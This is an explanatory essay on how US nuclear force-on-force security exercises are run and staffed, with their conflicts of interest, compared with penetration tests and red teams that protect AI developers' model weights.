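# Testing security by mock attack: nuclear force-on-force exercises and penetration tests of AI developers

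## What a mock attack tests, and what is being protected

A force-on-force exercise is a mock armed attack on a nuclear site. A team playing terrorists or thieves tries to reach the reactor's safety equipment or the stored uranium, and the site's guards try to stop it. Both sides use lasers and blank rounds instead of bullets. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the independent agency that licenses commercial reactors, runs these exercises at nuclear power plants. Congress made them compulsory in 2005, at least once every three years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*. The Department of Energy (DOE), which owns the country's nuclear weapons sites, and the Department of Defense use the same kind of exercise, according to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises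 at Nuclear Power Plants*.

The counterpart at companies that develop AI systems is the penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into an organisation's systems or premises to find weaknesses. The testers mostly work at computers, and their target is usually a set of files. Both kinds of test assume that the best way to find out whether defences work is to have somebody attack them.

### Why inspection is not enough

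In 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission carried out 162 security inspections at power plants and nuclear fuel plants, only 18 of them force-on-force, according to its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. The rest covered such things as who holds a badge, whether alarms are maintained, how guards train and whether they are fit for duty.

Much of that work is compliance inspection, which checks that the required parts exist and follow the rules. A performance test makes people or equipment do the job while somebody watches. According to the Department of Energy's *Protective Force Assessment Guide* (2016), a handbook for the department's own security assessors, an assessor checking compliance asks, for example, whether the training programme contains the required elements and whether each guard post has written orders, while one checking performance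 asks whether the training prepares guards for their work and whether the orders give them adequate guidance. The handbook puts more weight on performance, and it gives a practical reason for staging attacks. Assessors can watch some routine duties on a working day, but they can't count on being present for an emergency.

Security tests vary in scope, and a good result on a narrow one can mislead. The Department of Energy's *Physical Protection Program* (2021), an order that binds the department's staff and contractors, sets out three levels of test. An operability test shows whether a device has power and functions, but not whether it is useful. A performance test shows whether a device or system does what it should. A test of system effectiveness examines detection, assessment (working out what set off the alarm), delay and response together.

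The perimeter alarm at DOE's most sensitive sites is an example of what the middle level can establish. It must detect a person who walks, crawls, jumps, runs, rolls or climbs across it, with a detection probability of 90 percent at a confidence level of 95 percent. If the alarm never misses, testers need 29 crossings to support that figure, because an alarm that caught only 90 percent of intruders would still have about a 4.7 percent chance (0.9 to the power of 29) of detecting all 29. With 28 crossings, the chance would still be above 5 percent.

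A successful test of the alarm is good evidence that the alarm works, but it doesn't show whether the guards can stop an attack. In a hypothetical attack, the alarm sounds at once, an operator needs thirty seconds to find the intruders on camera, and the guards then need four minutes to reach the building. The walls and doors hold the attackers for three minutes. The alarm, camera, guards and doors might each pass a separate test, yet the attackers would be inside a minute and a half before the guards arrived. DOE's definition of a timely response therefore compares the time the attackers need with the time the responders need.

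People also fail in ways that no timetable predicts. *Additional Background on NRC's Force-on-Force Program*, a 2026 staff paper from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reports that exercises keep revealing weaknesses that are hard to see in security plans, even at plants that have been through several earlier rounds. For instance, because of what it saw in the exercises, the NRC told plants to improve how their guards move and identify targets, so that they would be less likely to shoot one another. A review of documents probably could not have revealed that problem. The NRC has some interest in praising its own programme, but the staff's praise for NRC-led exercises is easier to believe because the same paper proposed giving plants a larger part in designing the exercises.

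The 2025 inspection figures weakly support this. At power plants, inspectors completed 27 reviews of security training and 22 reviews of the equipment that plants had listed as needing protection, and recorded no findings. Force-on-force inspections produced five findings. Cybersecurity inspections, which involve no mock attackers, produced 41, so ordinary inspection can also find many problems, at least when a programme is young. The NRC began regular cybersecurity inspections only in 2022.

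A mock attack does not replace simpler checks. DOE's handbook describes performance testing as the most labour-intensive way to collect data and the most likely to cause safety or security problems of its own, and instructs assessors not to use it where another method would do. Full exercises also can't establish a figure like the alarm's 90 percent. An NRC inspection takes place every three years and normally includes two exercises, and staging 29 on a working reactor is not realistic. An exercise can, however, show whether the parts of a security system work together and where they fail to. For similar reasons, DOE's assessors don't treat an exercise as a simple win or loss. They judge the guards' performance against set standards and try to discount any distortions caused by the staging.

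### What the attackers want

At a power reactor, the danger is sabotage. Attackers try to destroy enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the pool of water that holds spent fuel, which could release radiation. Reactors have backups, so wrecking one pump may achieve nothing. Security planners therefore work with target sets. A target set is the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably damage the core or drain the spent fuel pool. If any one of three pumps could cool the core, and nothing else could, the three pumps would form a target set, and guards could prevent core damage by protecting any one of them.

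Theft matters more where the material could be used in a bomb. The NRC oversees two fuel plants that handle highly enriched uranium, BWX Technologies in Lynchburg, Virginia, and Nuclear Fuel Services in Erwin, Tennessee, and requires both to guard against theft as well as sabotage. DOE's weapons sites also face both threats. Unlike a saboteur, a thief has to get out with the material, which gives guards a second chance to stop the attack. DOE's assessors ask whether exercises test plans for pursuit and recovery as well as for keeping attackers out.

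An AI developer's most valuable possession is usually its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tightened its security for the release of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it explained that stolen weights would let people use a model without the company's protections. Attackers might also want to steal research secrets, such as the methods and code behind the next model, or to tamper with a model and leave it in place.

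Stealing uranium leaves a gap in a plant's inventory, but copying model weights leaves the original file in place, so the owner may never notice. Recovering the stolen copy would achieve little, since the thief can make more. The defender's best opportunity to stop the theft is while the data is leaving. Among more than 100 security controls, Anthropic singled out limits on the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are very large, these limits slow the theft enough to give the company time to detect and block it.

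An attacker at any of these places may already work there. Insiders were involved in nearly every documented case of nuclear theft or sabotage whose details are known, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026). An insider sabotaged the Doel-4 reactor in Belgium in 2014, and investigators never identified the person. A mock raid from outside does not test this threat well. DOE can assign a member of the site's staff to help the mock attackers plan and carry out their attack. This gives them an insider's knowledge, but it hardly reproduces the months a real insider could spend waiting and preparing.

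### Who chooses the threat and who stands guard

No site can defend itself against every conceivable attacker, so nuclear sites have a design basis threat, an official description of the attackers they must be able to defeat. In 2006 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, described the NRC's version in terms of the number of attackers and their training, weapons and tactics. The international definition, which *A State's Physical Protection Regime* reproduces, covers insiders as well as outsiders. According to the Congressional Research Service, the NRC revised its description in 2007 so that plants had to assume attackers might come in several teams and from several directions. A plant that did well in an exercise before that revision had shown what it could do against a less capable enemy. Exercise results from before or after the revision are not direct evidence of how a plant would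 perform against an attacker who exceeds the description.

The kinds of site differ in who makes these decisions and who lives with them.

| Site | Main danger | Who sets the security rules | Who owns and runs it | Who guards it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial power reactor | Sabotage | NRC | The licensee | The licensee's own guards or a guard company it hires |
| Highly enriched uranium fuel plant | Theft and sabotage | NRC | The licensee | The licensee's own guards or a guard company it hires |
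| Nuclear weapons site | Theft and sabotage | DOE | DOE owns it; contractors run it | Mainly contractors' guards |
| AI developer | Theft of weights or secrets, tampering | Largely the company | The company, often on rented computers | The company's security staff and its suppliers |

A licensee is the company that holds an NRC licence to operate a plant. It is responsible for the plant's armed guards, known as the protective force, even if it hires another firm to supply them. The NRC evaluates the guards, but the licensee pays for them. After a bad result, the licensee may face extra inspections and have to pay to fix the problems.

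DOE's position is more complicated. The government owns the weapons sites, and private contractors operate them under the direction of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for them. DOE has some federal guards of its own, and *DOE O 473.2A, Protective Force Operations* (Department of Energy, 2021) covers both those and the contractors' guards. Federal rules on the fitness and training of contractor guards (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016) apply at government-owned or leased sites whether or not a private company operates them. So DOE owns the sites, writes the security rules and pays the contractors, and one of its own offices assesses the result. Under DOE's handbook, the site under assessment runs the force-on-force exercise, rather than that office, because the assessors also want to see whether the site can hold one safely. That is a sensible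 reason, but it means that a contractor with an interest in keeping its contract helps run the test of its own guards.

No US agency licenses AI developers as the NRC licenses reactors, or sets a design basis threat for them. Anthropic chose its own for Claude Opus 4. The security standard it adopted was meant to protect against sophisticated non-state attackers, and the company said it still had work to do on the more sophisticated insiders. This is specific enough to show which threats a test against that standard would leave out. But a company that commissions a test of its defences generally also picks the testers and decides how much of the result to publish.

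### Penetration tests and red teams

An automated scan of a computer system only looks for known weaknesses. A penetration test exploits them to see how far an attacker could get and what damage might follow, as the Center for Internet Security's *CIS Control 18* explains, adding that people often confuse the two. A company that reports a clean scan has given its customers evidence much closer to an inspection showing that a nuclear site's alarms have power than to an exercise in which its guards arrived in time.

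According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) text in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, a penetration test measures how well a system resists attackers "within specified constraints", including time, resources and skills. These constraints help define the simulated attacker, as the design basis threat does at a reactor, but the client and the testers usually set them anew for each job. Two weeks of work by two people may be a good way to find bugs, but it is weak evidence about what a patient intelligence service could do in a year.

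A red team imitates a particular kind of attacker, typically over weeks or months, and tests both whether the barriers hold and whether the defenders notice and respond. NIST's *red team* entry defines it as a group that emulates a potential adversary against an organisation's "security posture" and also demonstrates what works for the defenders. Its methods need not be technical. NIST's *CA-8 Penetration Testing* includes deceiving people by email or telephone and looking over their shoulders, and treats attempts to get into the building as a further kind of test. A red-team exercise is the closest thing to a force-on-force exercise that an AI developer might buy.

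AI companies use the same term for something else. When a developer says it has "red-teamed" a new model, it often means that people tried to make the chatbot misbehave, for example by talking it into helping with a weapon. Tricks that get a model past its safeguards are called jailbreaks. Anthropic has one set of measures against misuse of the model and a separate set against theft of the weights. Someone who jailbreaks a model is still using it on the company's computers, where the company can watch for the trick and patch it, whereas someone who has the weights can run the model without the company's computers or permission. A model that resists every jailbreak anyone tries could still be stored on a badly protected server. From here on, "red team" means people who attack the company.

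Suppose a nuclear plant reports that its guards beat the mock attackers, or an AI developer reports that hired testers failed to reach its model weights. A strong defence would produce such a report, but so would weak attackers, guards who knew which night to expect them, or a contract that kept the testers away from the systems that mattered. What must we know about a test before a report that a site or company withstood it counts as evidence?

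## How a force-on-force exercise is run

Guards can win a mock battle by fighting well, or because of other people's choices about the attack plan, its timing and who counts as dead. In the exercises the NRC led through 2025, several organisations made those choices, including the plant being tested.

### The legal basis

The NRC has run force-on-force inspections regularly since 1991. Before September 11, 2001, each plant had one about every eight years, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*. After the attacks, the agency suspended the exercises and redesigned them, and had the new programme running by late 2004. In August 2005, Congress made the minimum of one inspection every three years law by adding section 170D to the Atomic Energy Act.

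A section of Title 42 of the U.S. Code requires the NRC to evaluate whether private guards can defend a licensed facility against the design basis threat that applies to it. The NRC decides which classes of facility this covers. The evaluation must include force-on-force exercises that simulate the threat "to the maximum extent practicable". If the guards' performance has a material defect, the NRC must ensure that the licensee corrects it. Each year the agency must also report the results of every evaluation to Congress, in a classified and an unclassified version.

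The law leaves the NRC to decide how many exercises to run, who writes the attack plan and who plays the attackers. The agency must mitigate any conflict of interest that could influence the result, but only "as the Commission determines to be necessary and appropriate". An outsider therefore learns little about an exercise's independence from knowing that it complied with section 170D.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) once led three exercises per inspection. It cut the number to two, and in 2014 it added a separate inspection in which its staff watch an exercise that the plant designs and conducts. The 2026 NRC staff paper lists three protections against conflicts of interest in the exercises that the agency leads. The mock attackers are independent of the plant, the NRC provides the laser equipment, and its inspectors write the scenarios. None of these protections applies to the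 exercises that the inspectors only watch. The type of exercise therefore matters when a plant reports a good result in one that the NRC inspected.

### Planning the attack

The plant knows the date of the exercise in advance. The NRC gives notice for safety and logistical reasons, and so that the plant can arrange two sets of guards, one to take part and one to protect the site. These are good reasons, but the notice means that the exercise tests guards who expect an attack that week, so it is weaker evidence of how quickly they would react on an ordinary night.

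After preparing in their offices, the inspectors spent a first week at the plant, called planning week. They toured the site, studied its written protective strategy and checked how many defenders it had and where they would take up position. They also ran tabletop drills, in which they tried a series of attacks on a mock-up of the plant and discussed what the police and emergency officials would do. These drills take little effort, since nobody has to run or shoot, and they helped the inspectors find out which attacks were worth staging. If the inspectors noticed in a drill that guards might have to cross open ground to reach a set of pumps, they could build an exercise around that weakness.

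The inspectors then wrote the attack scenarios, drawing on the drills, the tours, the plant's procedures and earlier inspection reports. Active-duty members of the US Special Operations Command, which oversees the military's commando units, provided technical support. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's report to Congress for 2025, the scenarios were meant to probe potential weaknesses in the plant's strategy. Defeating an attack aimed at a potential weakness is better evidence of security than defeating one picked at random. But two exercises can probe only a few of the weaknesses that a week of study might suggest.

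At the end of planning week, the inspectors gave the scenarios to the mock adversary force, a team that the nuclear industry manages. The team expanded the scenarios into detailed mission narratives, which the plant received after the inspectors had approved them.

The plant needed the narratives to prepare what the NRC calls the event and controller matrices, which are in effect the timetable of the attack and the instructions for its referees. It also needed them to work out how to simulate actions that would be unsafe on a working reactor site. Some people on the plant's side therefore learned the attack plan before the exercise, and the test depended on their keeping it from the guards. A 2013 NRC blog post described the target as a secret known only to the attackers and the inspection team, which is hard to reconcile with the procedure in the 2026 paper. Either the practice changed or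 the post simplified it.

In the two weeks between planning week and the exercises, the attackers developed and rehearsed their mission. The plant could use that time to challenge any part of a scenario it considered unrealistic, too vague or beyond the design basis threat. Without some right to object, a plant might fail against attackers it has no duty to defeat. But a plant also has an interest in facing an easier attack, so anyone with access to the full results should ask what the plant challenged and what the inspectors changed. The public can't check this, because the law protects the details of these inspections from disclosure.

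### Exercise week

During the exercises, the plant's normal guard force kept its live weapons and stayed out of the mock battle. A second force defended the plant with weapons that fired blanks. The attackers tried to reach and pretend to destroy a complete target set. At the two fuel plants, they could also try to steal uranium.

Two exercises were cancelled in 2025 because of bad weather. That was probably sensible, since participants run in the dark with heavy equipment, but a real attacker might choose to strike during a storm because it would hide them from cameras and slow the guards.

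After each exercise the plant critiqued its own performance, and the inspectors evaluated both the mock fighting and the critique. They checked the critique because guards can win without noticing what went wrong. For example, guards might stop the attackers even though half the guards never heard the order to move over the radio. If the critique misses the radio problem, the plant will probably still have it at the next exercise. The inspectors also verified that the plant had entered any deficiencies in its system for tracking and correcting problems. According to the 2013 post, they stayed on site until temporary protective measures were in place.

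The military advisers independently evaluated the attackers. An incompetent attack can make mediocre guards look good, and the guards' employer has little reason to point this out. The inspectors then rated the exercise.

The NRC does not publish its detailed procedure, including its exact rule for stopping an exercise. Its definitions of the possible results suggest that an exercise can end when the guards stop the attackers or when the attackers disable everything in the target set. Under the Department of Energy's 2016 handbook, a test at one of the department's sites normally ends when it has met its objectives or reached a time limit that the planners agreed beforehand. A serious safety or security event can also end it, and the people in charge can pause it to deal with a hazard or reposition the players.

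DOE allows a time limit because more guards and police would keep arriving during a real attack, while an exercise can include only a limited number of players. Without a limit, the first defenders could be left fighting alone long after help would have come. A limit that is too short would favor the defenders, who might only have to hold out until time ran out, so a fair limit depends on an accurate estimate of when help would arrive.

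### Lasers, referees and insiders

Nuclear sites simulate gunfire with the Multiple Integrated Laser Engagement System, or MILES. Each weapon carries a laser transmitter, and people, vehicles and sometimes buildings carry sensors. Firing a blank also sends out a laser pulse, and if the pulse reaches a sensor, the equipment registers a hit, so the players don't have to argue about who shot first.

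MILES gear simulates gunfire with lasers, which a bush or a thin door can stop, so a player may survive behind cover that would be useless in a real gunfight. Results also depend on the condition of the equipment. The NRC gets its gear through an agreement with DOE, and technicians test and calibrate it to a DOE standard. NRC staff considered letting plants use their own gear but found that its safety and capability were not standardised enough. The industry also preferred to keep using the NRC's equipment.

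An exercise needs controllers to follow the participants, enforce the rules, and simulate what lasers can't, such as blowing up a gate. Under DOE's handbook, each participant generally has one controller. To breach a door, the attackers carry a dummy charge of realistic size and put it in place. A controller checks the placement, throws a grenade simulator or opens the door to represent the blast, and decides who would have been hurt. Controllers may also pass messages to the operators who monitor the alarms. Guards who would normally come from outside the exercise area wait in a holding area until a controller releases them on a fixed schedule.

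These rulings can decide the result. In the hypothetical attack described earlier, the guards reached the building 90 seconds after the attackers got in. If the planners had overestimated the time needed to break through the doors by 100 seconds, the controllers would have held the attackers outside for that much longer, and the guards would have arrived first. This could happen without any cheating or faulty lasers. The NRC recognises that serious failures by controllers can make the outcome of an exercise impossible to determine.

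Planners also have to decide what the attackers know. A passive insider is an employee who helps the attackers, typically with information, without joining the fight. An older DOE definition describes passive insiders as people whose actions carry little risk of discovery and who are unwilling to kill or risk being killed. Exercises represent such a person mainly by giving the attackers information. DOE's attack team gathers the kind of inside information that real attackers could have under the department's threat guidance, according to the DOE Office of Enterprise Assessments' *Composite Adversary Team Program Manual* (2025). Attackers in an NRC exercise had a similar advantage, because the people who wrote their scenarios had read the plant's strategy and seen where its guards would be.

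### How the Department of Energy tests its sites

The Department of Energy's (DOE) current order on guard forces, DOE O 473.2A, dates from August 2021 and replaced its earlier provisions on performance test schedules. The detailed instructions are in a technical standard from DOE (2022), *Preparation and Conduct of Protective Force Performance Testing*, which is not public. The 2016 handbook gives a much fuller account than most public documents, but it is not on the list of current assessment guidance that DOE updated in April 2026, so its details may no longer match practice everywhere.

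Most DOE tests are smaller than a mock battle. A limited-scope performance test examines a particular skill, procedure or piece of equipment. It may be as simple as switching on flashlights to see whether they work, or it may include mock attackers and lasers. Assessors can interrupt it to collect data or steer it towards something they want to see. The test is therefore a poor imitation of an attack, but it helps assessors find out why something fails. If guards arrive late in a full exercise, for instance, a smaller test can show whether the delay came from the alarm operator, the radio or the time the guards took to put on their gear.

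Guards get very little warning of some of these tests. The DOE Office of Enterprise Assessments' *Office of National Security Assessments Appraisal Guide, Revision 2* (2026) describes limited-notice tests, which a small team of experts observes over two or three days. The team still contacts the responsible DOE offices two to three months ahead, but it typically gives the dates only to trusted agents, the people on the tested side who help arrange a test safely and must keep it secret. Limited notice can let the team see guards on something closer to an ordinary day, which is hard to do in a large exercise with two guard forces.

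Cost is another reason to keep tests small. Staff at the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee, which processes and stores enriched uranium for nuclear weapons, told investigators in 2003 that each live test cost between $50,000 and $85,000, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004). At those prices, the 29 flawless trials the alarm standard required would have cost roughly $1.5 million to $2.5 million if run as live tests.

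Sites ran most of their mock attacks as computer simulations. Y-12 used the Joint Conflict and Tactical Simulation (JCATS), which simulates how guards would respond to different attacks. Staff then checked selected simulations with live tests. This method lets a site study many attacks it could not afford to stage and spend its money on the few that look most informative. The live tests matter because the simulation's results depend on the assumptions in the model.

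Comparing simulations with live tests can also expose a bad live test. Before a June 2003 test at Y-12, JCATS simulations predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of the four scenarios, but they won all four. The mismatch alone didn't show which result was wrong, since the model might have underrated the guards. But it made the site manager suspicious, and the Inspector General found that two of the guards had seen the simulations the day before the test.

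The 2016 handbook sets out several ways to limit the advantage of knowing the date of a full exercise. During an earlier planning visit, the site holds a limited-notice response test, called a snapshot in time, which records where the guards are and how long each one takes to get ready. On the day of the exercise, the guards start from those positions, so a manager can't station extra people beside the target. The attackers start from places they could probably have reached without detection. Other guards, called the shadow force, wait nearby with live ammunition in case of a real emergency, and a controller keeps them apart from the players.

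According to the 2025 manual from the DOE Office of Enterprise Assessments, the attackers drive around the target by day and by night, then rehearse the attack at half speed and full speed. If they have no similar building to practise in, they mark out the target with chalk, tape or rope. Before the exercise, their leader explains the plan to the site's exercise director and controllers, and confirms with the site's senior controller how long each task will take and when controllers must step in. Afterwards, every attacker reports where they were at the end, whom they engaged and whether a laser or a controller "killed" them. Accounts from both sides help assessors tell whether the defenders performed well or just got lucky with a shot.

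The handbook told assessors to use scenarios representative of current threats, not the worst case. It also distinguished these exercises from the ones that validate a site's defences. A site that did well had shown that it could handle a plausible attack, but this was weaker evidence that it could handle the most capable attackers in its design basis threat.

In 2016, DOE's independent assessors developed the scenarios, and representatives of both the assessors and the site had to agree in writing. Disputes over whether a scenario was credible could go as high as the Deputy Secretary. In the NRC's 2026 paper, which draws on a comparison the agencies began in 2024, the site's own vulnerability analysts write a catalogue of scenarios, a federal security official at the site approves them, and the assessment team picks one. The later account is probably the better guide to current practice,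 and it fits the 2026 appraisal guide, under which assessors should use existing test plans where they can.

The assessors come from DOE's Office of Enterprise Assessments, which independently evaluates security across the department. Under the office's 2026 guide, they observe force-on-force tests, judge how realistic the scenario was as well as what happened in it, and can stop work that looks unsafe. If they discover a major vulnerability, such as an unacceptable risk that somebody could steal nuclear material, the office must tell the responsible DOE manager as soon as possible and confirm it in writing within 24 hours. For a full assessment of a site's security, officials have ten days to check the draft report for factual errors.

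DOE's Inspector General also provides an outside check, though not all of its security audits cover exercises. Its *Savannah River Nuclear Solutions, LLC Generally Met Requirements for Site Access* (2026), for example, examined security badges and found that certain employees could receive local badges before completing their drug tests, which has no bearing on whether the guards could stop an attack.

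### Who does what

| Job | NRC-led exercise, through 2025 | DOE exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the scenario | NRC inspectors, with military advice; the plant may challenge it | The site's analysts, with federal approval; assessors choose from the catalogue |
| Attacks | A team that the nuclear industry manages | Enterprise Assessments' own staff, with guards and federal agents from elsewhere in DOE |
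| Referees | Controllers, using instructions that the plant prepares | Controllers under the site's senior controller |
| Judges | NRC inspectors | Enterprise Assessments |

The NRC kept control of the scenario but left the attack to a team from the industry it regulates. DOE's assessors bring their own attackers but choose from a catalogue of scenarios written by the site's analysts. Using the catalogue saves a lot of work and makes the two sides less likely to argue over whether an attack is realistic. But it can't include an attack the analysts never thought of, and the site's defences may well have been designed without considering that attack either.

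Under both systems, people from the tested site help referee the exercise. This is practical because they know which doors open, which areas are radioactive and where the real guards are standing. But at DOE sites they may also serve as controllers for the attackers, ruling on whether a charge has gone off or an intruder is dead. The 2016 handbook allowed DOE's assessors to send an evaluator along with the attack team, partly to watch those controllers. The evaluator can note a doubtful ruling while the people involved are still on site to explain it.

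## Choosing the attackers

At US power plants, the mock attackers have nearly always come from the nuclear industry, and some have had good reasons to lose.

Guards who play attackers and win may embarrass colleagues or make trouble for the company they will return to as ordinary guards in two years. Even without an order to lose, an attacker can wait too long at a fence, or a planner can pick the second-best route. If the attackers' employer also sells guard services, it has reason to be cautious too, because a plant whose guards lose may hire another firm. Shared knowledge can spoil a test even when every attacker tries hard. If one company trains both sides, its guards may practise against the tactics they are about to face, or hear what the target is.

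### Attackers before 2004

The NRC held its first force-on-force exercises in 1982. Employees of the licensees played the attackers from the start, according to Zimmerman (2004), a set of letters from the head of the NRC's security office to its critics. Some were guards from the plant under test, and others came from the same company's other plants, from other licensees or from the police. The NRC chose the targets but did not supply the attackers. *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (Rivera, Raspa and Mulley, 2006), an inquiry by the NRC's Inspector General, who investigates the agency from within, also found that the industry was responsible for staffing the attacks from 1991 to 2001.

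Guards attacking their own plant have a very direct conflict of interest, yet attackers in this period often won. By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and at 27 of those tested the attackers simulated enough damage to cause a meltdown, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*. They did so even though the plants had strengthened their security before the tests. Attackers may therefore try to win despite having a reason to lose, but these results don't show how many more plants a disinterested team would have beaten.

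When the NRC reviewed the exercises after September 11, it criticized the attackers' skill. It wrote to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, that attackers "appeared to perform to the best of their ability", but that some had not used the offensive tactics expected of a credible, well-trained team (NRC 2004). A lack of offensive skill is plausible, since guards mostly train to defend. But a half-hearted assault can look like a clumsy one, so the observers' impression is only modest evidence that the attackers tried their best. In 2003 GAO recommended an adversary force trained in terrorist tactics.

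### The Wackenhut contract

NRC staff gave the agency's commissioners five options for supplying the attackers in December 2003. Plants could keep finding attackers for each exercise, or train their own teams to an NRC standard. The industry could set up a shared pool. The attackers could also come from the NRC and its contractors, or from elsewhere in the federal government.

The staff recommended the industry pool. An NRC team would have required hiring 40 full-time employees with security or special operations training, which the staff thought impossible by the October 2004 deadline. They also liked that attackers would return to their plants after two or three years and train the guards there.

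The industry would have preferred each plant to keep its own team. It worried that a single team would become so good with practice that it exceeded the design basis threat. This concern has some merit, because a team that has attacked dozens of plants may know things that no terrorist cell would. But the same argument could also be used to justify choosing unskilled attackers, and the NRC could address the concern by limiting the attackers' numbers, weapons and information.

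The commissioners approved the pool and told the staff to be ready to create an NRC team if the industry's attackers performed poorly. The paper they voted on did not mention DOE's June 2003 offer to supply both attackers and controllers. The official who drafted the options told the Inspector General's investigators that he had briefed the commissioners on DOE as a possible contractor, but not on its written proposal. The chairman and two commissioners did not recall hearing of the proposal. Rivera and colleagues concluded that the proposal was viable and should have been included in the paper.

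In June 2004 the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's lobby, chose the security company Wackenhut from two bidders and gave it a three-year contract to supply what became known as the Composite Adversary Force. This arrangement was less independent than having DOE provide the attackers. DOE would probably have hired them from a Wackenhut subsidiary, Wackenhut Services, but the subsidiary guarded no nuclear power plants, and its customer would have been a government department working for the regulator.

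Wackenhut then guarded 30 of the country's 64 nuclear power plants by POGO's count, and about half by the Inspector General's. The contract allowed only eight weeks to field a team, and NEI explained that the company already had the people, administration and experience to do so quickly.

The NRC official who drafted the options had pictured guards on loan from across the industry, and never considered that NEI might hire a security company. Several of his colleagues avoided learning about the bids because they did not want to influence the choice. The head of the NRC's security office was surprised by the result and immediately saw the apparent conflict of interest. The NRC had set standards for the attackers' fitness, training and tactics, but had let the industry choose who would employ them. A simple way to avoid the problem would have been to bar bids from companies that guarded power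 plants.

POGO called the arrangement a "blatant conflict of interest" and argued that no amount of NRC oversight could make the results believable. It also pointed out that Wackenhut personnel were responsible for the cheating at Y-12. Members of Congress and GAO questioned the contract at a House hearing in September 2004, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Wackenhut's Nuclear Security Contract Questioned by Members of Congress, GAO*. Representative Christopher Shays, a Connecticut Republican, said that drawing attackers from a company that guarded several plants raised "legitimate concerns about the integrity" of the exercises.

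### What the industry promised

Four days before the hearing, NEI made three promises to the NRC. The team's manager would report to Wackenhut's chief executive instead of the head of the division that supplied the guards. The team would recruit from all nuclear sites, including those that Wackenhut's competitors guarded. No attacker would take part in an exercise at their home site.

The last promise was probably the most useful, since it removed the most personal conflict of interest and anyone with the team's roster could check it. But it did not stop Wackenhut guards from attacking other Wackenhut plants. At the end of 2005, 73.3 percent of the team worked for Wackenhut, according to the NRC's *Annual Status Report on the Results of the Security Inspection Program*. Unless the company deliberately sent outsiders, roughly three in four attackers at a Wackenhut plant would have shared an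 employer with the defenders.

The new reporting line was weaker because the managers of the guards and of the attackers both answered to a chief executive with an interest in keeping both kinds of contract. An NRC official visited Wackenhut's headquarters to check the organisation chart and met the chief executive, but NEI's head of security admitted that NEI had only the company's word for who the attackers' manager really answered to. In March 2006 that manager moved to another job at Wackenhut. The move was not improper, but a manager who may return to the ordinary business has a reason to stay on good terms with the people who run it.

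Rivera and colleagues judged the steps reasonable, but found that nobody could guarantee complete separation between the guards and the attackers, or rule out that the two sides of the company exchanged details of the scenarios. The promises were voluntary, and the NRC had no legal power to enforce them.

Wackenhut had a commercial reason to field competent attackers, because NEI could end the contract with ten days' notice if the team failed to meet the NRC's standards. But Wackenhut had little to gain by going far above those standards when its customer was the plants' own lobby, which had already worried about attackers becoming too good.

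One commissioner told the investigators that he saw no conflict, because the NRC designed, executed and evaluated the scenarios. This is a fair reply to the charge that Wackenhut was evaluating itself, but a weaker one to the charge that the attackers might hold back. They could still make a feeble attack even if an inspector chose a hard target and judged the result honestly.

The NRC responded to that second charge by watching the attackers. Its contractors followed them throughout each exercise, and inspectors stood where they had a good view, though one NRC manager accepted that nobody could observe everything. The military advisers who evaluate the attackers are a stronger safeguard, because they know what a competent assault looks like and their careers don't depend on a power company or a guard company. According to the NRC's 2026 staff paper, the advisers and inspectors also oversee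 the team to make sure it is prepared and to catch conflicts of interest.

The advisers' early involvement matters because the attackers write their own detailed mission plans. If a team followed a timid plan flawlessly, an observer who arrived only for the battle might see nothing wrong. Even a good adviser will find it easier to spot a bad route than to work out why the team chose it. The advisers' evaluations are not public, so outsiders can't tell how often they have criticised an attack or how the NRC responded.

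### A second team, and the choice in 2019

In February 2018 Entergy and NextEra, which each operate several nuclear plants, left NEI and could not agree on terms for using its attackers. They proposed their own team, the Joint Composite Adversary Force. *Options for a Long-Term Alternative to the Nuclear Energy Institute Composite Adversary* (Doane, 2019) describes the team's history. Margaret Doane, then the NRC's most senior staff official, wrote the paper for the commissioners.

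Under the first version of the proposal, Entergy and NextEra would each have used their own guards to attack their own plants, so a successful attack would have directly hurt the attackers' employer. Team directors from each company would have supervised the other's attackers, but the proposal did not separate management of the attackers from management of the defending guards. The NRC staff thought the conflict of interest could be worse than under the NEI contract. They approved the team after about four months, with extra oversight that cost the two companies $455,296 in 2018.

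The NRC also needed a permanent policy. Its staff asked DOE, two branches of the defence establishment and the National Guard whether they could supply attackers, but only the West Virginia National Guard was interested. The staff then compared three sources of attackers.

| Source of attackers | Risk of a conflict of interest | Time needed to start | Where attackers go afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
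| Teams managed by the industry | Highest of the three | None for the existing teams | Mostly back to guarding plants |
| A company under contract to the NRC | Depends on its ties to the industry | 14 to 17 months | Depends on the company |
| West Virginia National Guard | Lowest of the three | 10 to 13 months | Back to their unit |

The National Guard also appeared to be the cheapest option, although the industry had shared only limited information about its own costs. The staff nevertheless recommended the industry's teams, giving little weight to cost and more to what attackers would do with their knowledge. Over 18 to 24 months, an attacker learns about deception, explosives and how to get past the defences of many plants. Sending that person back to a guard force improves its training and keeps dangerous knowledge inside the industry. Some of the staff disagreed and wanted the National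 Guard, partly because it would remove the conflict of interest entirely.

The dissenters had the better case if the purpose is to find out whether a plant is secure. Guards learn from playing attackers, but they could do much of that in plants' own annual exercises and leave the NRC's tests to outsiders. Job rotation spreads the lessons, but it also gives attackers a reason to please their future bosses. However, the National Guard had not yet run such a team, and the existing teams had met the NRC's standards.

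In October 2019 the commissioners approved the industry's teams and allowed plants to propose more, subject to staff approval. In 2026 there were still two teams, one managed by NEI and the other by Entergy and NextEra.

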